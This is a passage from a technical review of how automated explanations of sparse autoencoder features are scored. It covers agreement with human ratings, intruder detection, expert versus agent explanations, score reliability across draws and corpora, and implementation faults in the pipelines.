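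Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three handicapped versions on the same data, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the gap on each measure separately. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. For interpretability scores, the gap to the frozen-encoder version matters most, because it shows how much training the encoder improves the score. A small gap to the soft-frozen version mainly shows that detection is insensitive to the decoder.

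## How closely scores track human judgement

When one language model writes an explanation and another scores it, descriptions that mean little to a person could still score well. Researchers have compared the scores with human judgement in three ways. Some had people rate explanations and checked whether the ratings followed the scores. Others checked whether people and models found the same features easy to recognise, without using explanations. In one recent study, experts wrote careful explanations and ran them through the usual tests. The scores matched human judgement fairly well in the first two kinds of comparison and badly in the third.

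### Rating explanations one passage at a time

Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings for 81 explanations of SAE features. A rater saw an explanation with a passage and rated it as unrelated to the text (1), vaguely related (2), incomplete but present in the text (3), or describing the activation of the tokens (4). The study used 700 passages in total, and each explanation's human score was its average rating over at least five of them.

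| Automated score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With only 81 explanations, the true correlation could be from about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and from about 0.4 to 0.7 for detection, so the study doesn't establish that fuzzing is closer to human opinion than detection. The gap between the top three scores and the bottom two is better supported. That gap is a reason for caution about embedding scoring, even for the quick first sorting that Paulo and colleagues recommend.

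Fuzzing may also have had an advantage because it resembles the raters' task. The fourth option makes sense only if the raters could see which tokens were active, and a fuzzing scorer also sees marked tokens, while a detection scorer does not. But fuzzing reached 0.69 despite giving less repeatable scores than detection.

The scale doesn't penalise explanations for being too broad. All four options concern how well the explanation fits the passage shown, and the fourth suggests that raters saw only activating passages. "Verbs of movement" describes the active token in "were forced to retreat" well enough, so it could get a high rating on every passage that activates the return-and-reversal feature. The rater would never see the sentence about walking to the shops, which shows that the explanation is too broad. The average also hides some differences. An explanation that is exactly right on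 half the passages and vaguely related to the other half gets a 3, the same as one that is incomplete on all of them.

Paulo and colleagues don't report how closely raters agreed with one another, which makes the correlation of 0.69 hard to judge. If a second group's average ratings correlated with the first group's at 0.7, even a perfect scoring method would be expected to correlate with the human averages at only √0.7, or about 0.84.

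### The first human comparisons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations of neurons. One concern was that an explanation might lead the simulator to the right predictions in a way that no person could follow, which Atkinson and Feucht call steganography. According to their notes, people preferred the explanations with higher scores, which is evidence against steganography.

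People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 at the time, but Atkinson and Feucht report that judges later slightly preferred the MAIA agent's descriptions of artificial neurons to those written by people.

Lee and colleagues compared prompts using blind ratings, which they did themselves because they thought the task needed too much attention and expertise for crowdsourcing. Each of the five raters judged one neuron from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, which gave 240 evaluations per explainer. For each neuron, raters saw its activations beside five explanations, one from each prompt format, then rated each explanation and picked the best.

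With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, human ratings and simulation scores ranked the five formats in the same order, except that third and fourth place were swapped. Raters picked the winning format's explanation as the best for 32.5% of the neurons and OpenAI's for 14%. With GPT-4 as the explainer, there was no clear ranking of the formats on which the two measures could agree.

This agreement is between averages, so a score that ranks five prompts correctly over many neurons can still be a poor guide to any single explanation. All the neurons in the human study had also scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's original run, so the ratings provide little evidence about the far more common neurons that OpenAI's pipeline explained badly.

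### Asking a crowd

Two members of that group later found a way to use crowd workers after all. In *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of image models, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk label pictures instead of judging explanations. They see 15 pictures and a concept, such as "lizard", and select the pictures that contain it. The researchers then calculate the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations. Because the labels also cover pictures that leave the neuron inactive, an explanation that is too broad scores lower, which did not happen in earlier crowdsourced studies.

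Labelling everything would be expensive. At 0.4 cents per label, with three raters for each of 50,000 pictures, a single explanation would cost $600. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore chose the pictures that matter most to the correlation, drawing each one with a probability proportional to

|*a* × *c* + 0.001|

Here *a* is the neuron's activation on the picture and *c* is an estimate of how much the picture shows the concept, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The estimate comes from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Each label then gets a weight that corrects for how likely the picture was to be drawn. This method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

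The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear concepts. For a rare concept, errors at that rate swamp the correct labels. Suppose one picture in 100 contains the concept and two raters both say that a particular picture does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is

0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

Oikarinen and colleagues used the probability, whereas a majority vote would have counted the picture as a certain yes. Replacing the fixed 1 in 100 with SigLIP's estimate for each picture cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

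The study covered five explanation methods on 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, at a total cost of $720. The table compares the average correlation when the labels come from SigLIP and when they come from people, using the fixed 1 in 100.

| Method | ResNet, SigLIP | ResNet, people | ViT, SigLIP | ViT, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
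| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

On the ViT model, people and SigLIP ranked the methods in the same order. On ResNet, SigLIP ranked Describe-and-Dissect fourth and people ranked it second, though several of the differences are within the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the order as stable and take this as support for using SigLIP as an evaluator. Their other set of results matches SigLIP's order on ResNet more closely, but it isn't independent support because it uses SigLIP's estimates to interpret the human ratings.

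MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use large language models, but neither beat the best simpler method. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these two produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the strongest activations. They also warn that crowd workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over equally correct technical ones. They expect methods that use language models to do better on SAE features, so these rankings may not apply to pipelines that interpret language models.

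### People in the scorer's place

Three papers from 2026 include small human studies to justify using a language model as the judge. In two of them, people did the same task as the scorer.

*RouterInterp* (2026) explains how mixture-of-experts models select a few of their many sub-networks to process each token. Two people and the scorer independently labelled each example. The scorer agreed with a person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. *RouterInterp* describes the scorer as at least as consistent as a human rater, which is a little strong for a small study that found no significant difference.

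*C²R* (2026) proposes a new way of training SAEs. To check its interpretability scores, three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's prediction task on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. The model matched people on 97.3% of the predictions, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was only 0.74. A mismatch rate of 2.7% averages less than one mismatch per feature, but with 15 predictions per feature, a single mismatch can change a feature's score by 0.07. If most features score near the top of the scale, that is enough to change their order and lower the correlation.

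Such studies can't reveal faults in the test itself, because the person answers the same questions as the scorer. If the random passages are too easy, for example because none of them contains "stop", a person given the explanation "the word *stop*" will also get a perfect score. Agreement with people shows only that the scorer reads explanations competently.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated how plausible an agent's explanations of 40 features were, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. Each explanation described what activates the feature, how the feature affects the output, and how the two are related. The annotators' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 with each other. When a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass, the system's verdict matched one annotator's on 38 features and the other's on 37. The annotators agreed less often about how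 a feature's input and output were related, doing so on 70% of the features.

Agreement on plausibility is high, but a plausible explanation can be wrong. Annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found a clear theme in most sets of top-activating sentences for random directions in BERT, and would presumably have rated a label naming that theme as plausible.

### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

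Paulo and Belrose used intruder detection, their odd-one-out test, to find out whether people and models recognise the same features without being given a label. Each question shows five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

For the return-and-reversal feature, the four activating passages might mention a retreat, a return, circling back and going back, while the fifth, the intruder, is about a baritone. The software puts double angle brackets around the active tokens in the four. It also marks random tokens in the intruder, as many as the average number marked in the other passages, rounded down. All four activating passages come from the same decile of activation strength, and a feature's score is the accuracy averaged over deciles.

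The authors acted as the human evaluators and judged 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2. Most features came up in 10 to 20 questions. They shuffled the questions and hid the deciles to avoid learning a feature as they went along. They picked the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% in the strongest deciles. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven.

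Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions on each of the same features. Its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy, higher than any of the correlations with human ratings in the delphi study. Paulo and Belrose acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because people and models had different tasks in the earlier study and the same task in this one.

People mostly found the features easier than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose take this as good news, since it suggests the model wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Other models also came reasonably close to human judgement, with ordinary correlations of 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.78 for QwQ 32B, 0.77 for Llama 70B and 0.64 for Llama 8B, compared with 0.84 for Claude.

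Two people judged a smaller set of 40 features, and their results correlated at 0.87. Claude's results correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. These figures are imprecise because each feature came up in only three to five questions. With four questions, the measured accuracy of an evaluator whose true accuracy is 65% will often be off by 24 percentage points by chance. A correlation of 0.87 would be unlikely if the two people had answered different questions, so they may have answered the same ones.

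The marks could also make the test easier than it looks. They fall on the tokens the feature responds to in the activating passages, while in the intruder they can fall anywhere. An evaluator might pick out the intruder because the marks on "to the" look arbitrary, without working out what the other four passages have in common. People and models could both use this clue, so they wouldn't necessarily disagree because of it.

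Despite these reservations, the test is another check on the older scores. On the 56 features, human accuracy correlated with fuzzing at 0.69 and with detection at 0.50. A feature that people can recognise from examples therefore tends to get a good fuzzing score, but a fair number of features score well on one test and badly on the other.

### When the intruder activates the feature too

Paulo and Belrose also used the test to find out whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If the feature's meaning didn't depend on its strength, nobody could identify that passage more often than chance, which is 20%.

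When one weak passage was mixed with four of the strongest, Llama 70B picked it out 51% of the time. When one strong passage was mixed with four weak ones, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possibly because the strong passage looks like the clearest example of the feature, so Llama picks one of the vaguer ones instead. If a feature measured the degree of something, the test should be about equally hard in both directions. Paulo and Belrose found no clear evidence of features that work this way. They also conclude that most features can't be simple on-off signals with a single meaning.

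People usually read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, so even a rating that all raters agree on may apply only to those passages.

### Replacing the reader with embeddings

Intruder detection still needs a capable language model. Paulo and Belrose tried to avoid this with example embedding scoring, which uses a model of only 22 million parameters to turn passages into embeddings. For each new passage, the software calculates

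*s* = average similarity to activating passages − average similarity to non-activating passages

Similarity is cosine similarity, as in embedding scoring, and the score is the AUROC of *s*. For example, an activating passage with similarities of 0.30 and 0.22 has an *s* of 0.08, so it ranks above a non-activating passage with similarities of 0.25 and 0.24, which has an *s* of 0.01.

This score's correlation with human intruder accuracy was only 0.48, well below Claude's 0.84 and about the same as detection's. The embedding model probably doesn't interpret the angle brackets correctly, so the method, like embedding scoring, is weak on features that depend on one word. Paulo and Belrose still consider it promising because it is fast.

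### Where delphi's explanations fail

Researchers can also score explanations written by people. In the comparison of explainers by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations scored about as well as those from the larger models on fuzzing, detection and embedding scoring. Median embedding scores were 0.71 for people, 0.70 for Claude and 0.67 for Llama 70B. EleutherAI had earlier found that human and model explanations were similar, so similar scores were to be expected.

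The result was very different when the experts did more than describe a set of passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied delphi in a project for SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They began with the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote delphi's explanations. They required each explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, fit in two short sentences, withstand attempts to disprove it, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output.

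They judged 19 of the 50 explanations faulty:

| Fault | Explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens that obscure the main pattern |
| Output feature described only by its input | 7 | Misses that the feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", when the tokens all end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words, where 14 would do |

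The 38% failure rate is specific to these criteria. Delphi's standard explainer gets no information about what a feature does to the output, so the seven failures on output features reflect a limit of the method more than mistakes by the explainer. Not counting those, 12 of the 50 (24%) failed. The sample is small and comes from one layer, and the people who set the criteria also applied them.

### An agent and a group of experts

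Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these faults. It could look at passages from different ranges of activation strength, write sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, change one element of a sentence at a time, and raise or lower the feature's activation while the model generated text. It could also save observations, because it tended to lose early findings during long runs.

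The agent corrected some errors. Delphi had linked one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the feature responded to nouns about television. The agent also put much of its effort into raising the score. For one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times, trying to gain 2%. It rarely used the tool for changing the model's output, because nothing it learned from doing so raised the detection or fuzzing score. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so explaining a million features would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million.

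For comparison, researchers experienced in interpretability wrote their own explanations with Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and change activations. The table gives the average scores on the 27 features explained by all three methods.

| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
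| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi, but the experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages over three tests. The experts trail delphi by 16 percentage points on the averages and by 27 on detection alone. The experts had the highest average on only one of the 27 features.

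On embedding scoring, the experts were almost level. This suggests that their explanations described the right kind of text but lost points when a language model had to apply them as rules. The evidence is weak, though, because embedding scoring had the lowest correlation with human ratings in the delphi study and is not very sensitive to exact wording.

### A limit in the features or a fault in the scorer

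Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many SAE features have no clean description, which would limit how high scores can go with any method. To support this, they group the features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token.

| Token concentration | Features | Best of the three | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
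| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Under 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The best scores fall as activations spread over more tokens. A ceiling on scores could explain why the agent didn't beat delphi on the most spread-out features, where the two are only two points apart, but not why the experts did so much worse than both. The experts trail the best score by the most, almost 22 points, on features that depend mainly on one token, even though these should be the easiest to describe.

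One expert wrote that a feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This explanation scored 59% on detection, while delphi's, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. For delphi's to score that high, nearly all the activating test passages must have contained "so far", which the expert's explanation also covers. A careful reader using the expert's explanation would have accepted all of these and could have lost points only on the few other passages with "thus far" or "to date".

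If half the test passages activated the feature, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests, the scorer could have got 59% by accepting only 18% of the activating passages and none of the others, or by accepting all the activating passages and 82% of the others, perhaps because those contained "so" or "to". Either way, the scorer misapplied an explanation that was at least as accurate as delphi's. The feature itself can't account for the low score, because delphi's label for it had scored 97.5%.

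Another expert explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, although it had held up in manual tests. An unrelated explanation would score about 50%, so these low scores suggest the scorer was applying the explanation almost in reverse.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also recognise this problem, and argue that the scorer penalises qualities they had asked the experts for, such as edge cases, exact boundaries and effects on the output. When experts looked beyond the strongest activations, they found noisier patterns and added qualifications to cover them, which gave the scorer more conditions to misread. The people in Paulo and colleagues' study did not have this problem, probably because their explanations resembled a model's.

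Some low scores arise because the test doesn't suit the explanation, not because the scorer judged it badly. The expert wrote that one output feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The expert's may be the better explanation, but a person would also find it hard to use for sorting passages, because it describes what comes next.

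The claim that the experts' explanations are better also rests mainly on the criteria the experts were trying to meet. Two further experiments would help settle this. In the first, people would replace the scorer and use the experts' explanations to sort the same passages. If they did much better than Claude Haiku 4.5, the problem would lie with the scorer. In the second, readers would see passages from the whole range of activations, including near-misses, and then choose between the experts' explanations and delphi's without knowing which was which.

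Anyone who trains or selects explainers by these scores risks teaching them to leave out accurate detail. This happened to the agent, whose explanations became more like delphi's as Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and delphi, without investigating the features any further.

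## Repeating a measurement: draws, corpora and re-implementations

Keeping the highest-scoring of several explanations makes sense only if the same one would score highest again on fresh passages or in another group's version of the test. Those versions differ a good deal, and the table compares five of them. Chen supplied the details of Neuronpedia's and SAEBench's passages by examining Neuronpedia's stored runs and running SAEBench's code.

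| Pipeline | Passage length (tokens) | Strongest activation | Activating passages | Non-activating passages | Marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, as published | 32 | Anywhere | 100, ten per decile | 100 random | Fuzzing: wrong marks in non-activating passages | Balanced accuracy |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small fuzzing | 17 | Middle token in 91% | 20 | 5 | Wrong marks in non-activating passages | Balanced accuracy, as Chen recalculates it |
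| SAEBench | 21 | Middle token in 90% | 4 | 10 random | None | Share correct |
| OpenAI | 64 | Anywhere | 5 strongest | 5 random | None | Pooled correlation |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | 32 | Anywhere | 10 strongest | 10 random | Fuzzing: wrong marks in activating passages | AUROC for detection and fuzzing |

"Fuzzing" therefore refers to at least two tests. For the return-and-reversal feature, a wrong item in delphi's published version might be a passage about frozen pizzas with "snacks" marked. In the version that van der Ben and colleagues used, it might be "were forced to retreat" with "were" marked, which is much harder to reject.

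The test called "detection" also differs between implementations. A scorer that misses all the weaker activations loses points on delphi's version, but not on one that uses only the ten strongest passages.

Even simulation, the oldest test, has changed. Van der Ben and colleagues define their simulation score as a correlation over tokens, as OpenAI did, but in their published prompt they ask for one number per passage. If their software used the prompt as printed, each correlation would be calculated from perhaps 10 or 20 numbers, compared with 640 in OpenAI's test. With only ten numbers, random guesses would often score 0.3 or −0.3.

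### Changing one choice at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues set out to measure how much of a score depends on such choices. They used SAEs trained on two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. Each feature got scores for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

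- *Draw*: the software picked ten passages at random from a pool of the feature's 100 strongest, and the explainer wrote a new explanation. They did this five times.
- *Corpus*: they explained and scored the same features on the Pile, on C4 (another collection of web text), on Wikipedia and on computer code from GitHub.
- *Explainer*: GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations instead of Gemini Flash.
- *Wording*: Gemini Flash paraphrased each explanation three times, and they scored every version on the same passages.

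Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose the features' underlying scores have a variance of 0.01, and repeated scores for the same feature have a variance of 0.03. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, so three quarters of the variation in any one set of scores is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues count an ICC of 0.75 or more as good, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and anything lower as poor.

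The table gives their results for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

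Rewording an explanation hardly changes its simulation or detection score, which suggests that the scores depend on meaning. Gemini Flash both paraphrased and scored the explanations, so its own paraphrases might have been unusually easy for it to process. But when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICCs were still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

Scores vary far more when the passages change. In one example, all five draws produced almost the same explanation of a Pythia feature, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The explanations were too similar to account for those swings, so they must come from the passages. Similar explanations from two runs therefore don't show that their scores will agree. The average similarity between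 explanations from different draws was high, at 0.89 for Pythia on a scale where identical texts get 1.

### Draws that shift every feature

Van der Ben and colleagues write that average scores are stable across most conditions and hide the instability of individual features. This is true of detection, whose average for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but not of simulation or purity.

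| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

If the software had drawn each feature's passages independently, chance would move an average over more than 200 features by only about 0.02. These averages move by as much as 0.65, and they follow almost the same pattern in two unrelated models. Something about each draw must therefore affect all the features in the same way. The software may have reset its random number generator for each feature, so that a given draw took passages from the same places in the ranked list for every feature.

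The ICC that van der Ben and colleagues chose for draws counts a shift common to all features as noise, even though the shift leaves their order unchanged. This explains the negative values, which make no sense as shares of variance. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the common shift would raise the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia, and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still poor, so most of the instability does not come from the common shift.

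But this isn't true of simulation in general. When Chen kept the explanations fixed and had Jev predict every token, scores from two halves of the same set of passages agreed at about 0.9.

### Small samples and scores near chance

Each corpus in the experiments consisted of 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active at least once in the Pile sample, only 143 had at least ten activating passages. The other 115 had fewer, so a pool of their 100 strongest passages can't have consisted only of activating ones. Either the pool was smaller, or some draws gave the explainer passages where the feature was inactive.

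The test sets are also small. With ten activating and ten non-activating passages, each yes-or-no answer changes the detection score by 0.05. The standard deviation of Pythia's detection scores within a draw was about 0.05, so typical features differed by about one answer, which is too little to rank them reliably.

Those detection scores averaged about 0.62, which is surprisingly low given that delphi's median was 0.74 on a test that includes weak activations. The prompt may partly explain this. It keeps delphi's confusing instruction about "mislabeled" tokens, but the published version has none of the worked examples that might show the scorer what to do.

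Fuzzing did even worse, with averages of roughly 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance and similar to its results in delphi's first version. If nearly every feature scores close to 0.5, there are few stable differences for an ICC to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing alone. Their evidence supports that advice for their version of the test, but it has little bearing on delphi's published version, which had a median score of 0.76 and agreed best with human ratings.

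A larger test should be more reliable, and there is a standard formula for estimating by how much. If one run has a reliability of ICC, the average of *k* runs has a reliability of

*k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

Delphi's 100 activating passages amount to ten draws of ten. Setting *k* = 10 in the formula raises the detection ICC from 0.18 to 0.68 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.43 on Apertus. These estimates are slightly too high, because ten draws also average over ten explanations and delphi writes only one.

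Delphi's own scores give a much higher estimate of reliability. The middle half of its detection scores ran from 0.63 to 0.85, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.16. If a scorer answers 74% of 200 questions correctly, chance variation in the questions adds a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the reliability would be about 0.96. But this assumes that the explanation stays the same, and an explainer given different passages might write a better or worse one. The reliability of delphi's full pipeline probably lies between these estimates. Repeating the whole pipeline with the larger test would show where.

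### Top-ten lists

Someone who wants a few good features to inspect or steer with cares about which features come out on top. To measure whether two runs choose the same ones, van der Ben and colleagues use the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They divide this by the value expected by chance, which for two lists of *k* features chosen from *N* is

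*k* / (2*N* − *k*)

The result, called lift, is 1 if the lists overlap no more than random lists would. Here are the average lifts for top-ten lists, again for Pythia and then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.8 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.0 | 6.2 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 2.2 |
| Corpus | 0.7 / 1.0 | 4.3 / 9.2 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.9 / 4.6 |
| Explainer | 12.2 / 6.1 | 2.6 / 6.1 | 8.6 / 8.6 | 20.8 / 3.8 |
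| Wording | 28.2 / 43.8 | 42.9 / 43.8 | 9.3 / 12.1 | 42.9 / 30.2 |

The lifts look large because random lists barely overlap. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average. Two lists that share one feature have a Jaccard index of 1/19, compared with 10/490 by chance, so the lift is about 2.6. A lift of 43 means the lists share about nine features.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating a lift of at least 2 as a pass. That is a very lenient standard for a single pair of lists, since one shared feature is enough and about a third of random pairs have one. Averaging over many pairs makes the result less dependent on luck but doesn't make the standard stricter. For draws, detection on Pythia passes with a lift of 2.1, although its lists shared less than one feature on average. Fuzzing also passes easily for draws, yet it is the score they trust least. Reporting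 the number of shared features alongside the number expected by chance would be clearer.

Top-ten lists can also be unstable when the scores are fairly reliable. With detection on Pythia, changing the explainer gave an ICC of 0.75, but the two lists shared only one feature (a lift of 2.6). Ties may be one reason. When scores move in steps of 0.05, many features can share the same high score, so which ten make the list is partly arbitrary.

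A score threshold avoids arbitrary choices among tied features, but features near the threshold can still cross it from run to run. Keeping only features that pass in several draws would be safer.

### The same features in different corpora

A feature for legal language should score differently on court judgments and on source code, so a low ICC between those two corpora would reflect something real about the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but report that agreement was still poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general text collections. With samples this small, part of that disagreement must come from which passages were drawn, as it did when they redrew passages from one corpus.

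The outcomes differ between examples. In one, the explainer linked a Pythia feature to bacteria and infection on the Pile, and to comments about computer viruses on GitHub. The simulation scores were 0.87 and 0.79, respectively, and one feature could plausibly cover both meanings.

An Apertus feature is harder to interpret because its explanation changed with the corpus: headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub. All four explanations had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Someone who ran the pipeline on only one corpus could not have told from the score that the explanation might fail elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion in BERT. Here it occurs in SAE features, and the automated scores seem to confirm each explanation.

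Paulo and colleagues had concluded that it makes little difference whether the text comes from the SAE's training data. This conflicts less with the Pythia result than it seems to, because they compared typical scores, and Pythia's average detection scores also varied little, from 0.66 to 0.69 across the four corpora. The average can stay stable while the scores of individual features change a lot, as long as about as many rise as fall. So one corpus may be enough to estimate how well an SAE scores overall, but a label for a particular feature needs testing on text from other corpora.

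Whether a feature gets a score at all also depends on the corpus. Of the 258 Pythia features active in the Pile sample, 236 were active in C4, 223 in GitHub code and 215 in Wikipedia, but only 190 were active in all four.

### Comparing SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues' main claim is that pipeline choices account for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design does. They compared Standard, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK limits how many features are active on average across a batch of tokens) and estimated how much of the variation came from each source. The percentages are for Pythia, then Apertus.

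| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives somewhat different ones, such as 11% for SAE design in detection on Apertus. The appendix figures add up to about 100% without counting the stable differences between features, so they can't be shares of the total variation. They also depend on the alternatives tested. Replacing the Pile with source code is a drastic change, and a study that compared only web collections would probably have found a smaller share for the corpus.

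An average can be reliable even when individual scores vary. If each feature's score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 features, as in SAEBench, has a standard error of only 0.003. The main risk for comparisons between SAEs is a change that moves all the scores in the same direction, as the draws did for simulation.

The averages give reason for concern. On Pythia, detection averaged 0.66 for two designs and 0.68 for Matryoshka. That 0.02 gap is about as large as the difference between the highest and lowest of the five draws. The largest difference between designs was in simulation, where Matryoshka scored 0.44 standard deviations below Standard, but those two designs were practically equal on fuzzing.

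On Apertus, the same BatchTopK SAE had an average detection score of 0.70 in the experiment comparing designs and 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, although the corpus, explainer and scorer were the same. The other designs each averaged 0.62, so two measurements of one SAE differed by as much as the measurements of different designs. This supports the paper's warning more directly than the percentages do. The two experiments sampled different features, but chance should change averages over samples of this size by only about 0.01. The experiments may have included different numbers of features with very few activating passages, which could explain the difference.

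The design comparison has other weaknesses. It used one SAE per design for each subject model. The Apertus SAEs also differed in number of features (51,200 for Matryoshka and 65,536 for the others) and training length. In most of the SAEs, about 160 features are active at once, compared with fewer than 60 in those that Paulo and colleagues explained. Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the study can't show how much changing the scorer would add to the variation.

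### Faults in the code

Two groups can also get different scores when they intend to run the same test. Chen found several reasons for this while rebuilding the pipelines' test items.

The most damaging problem involves the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many language models expect at the start of a text. GPT-2 Small produces extremely large activations at the first position, whatever token is there. The SAE that Chen studied was trained on text that began with the marker. Without it, the first real word takes that position, and its activations were about 29 times the typical size. For the median feature, that word accounted for 84% of the total activation.

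Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's stored passages, and their median correlation with the stored values was 0.082 without the marker and 0.978 with it. The code runs without error either way, so a researcher who forgot the marker could have an explainer describe thousands of features from almost meaningless activations. Ignoring the first position also fixes most of the problem and gives a correlation of 0.985.

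Paulo and colleagues used sequences that all began with this marker. According to Chen, delphi's current code doesn't add it. Anyone running the current version on an SAE that needs the marker would therefore have to add it to reproduce the published method.

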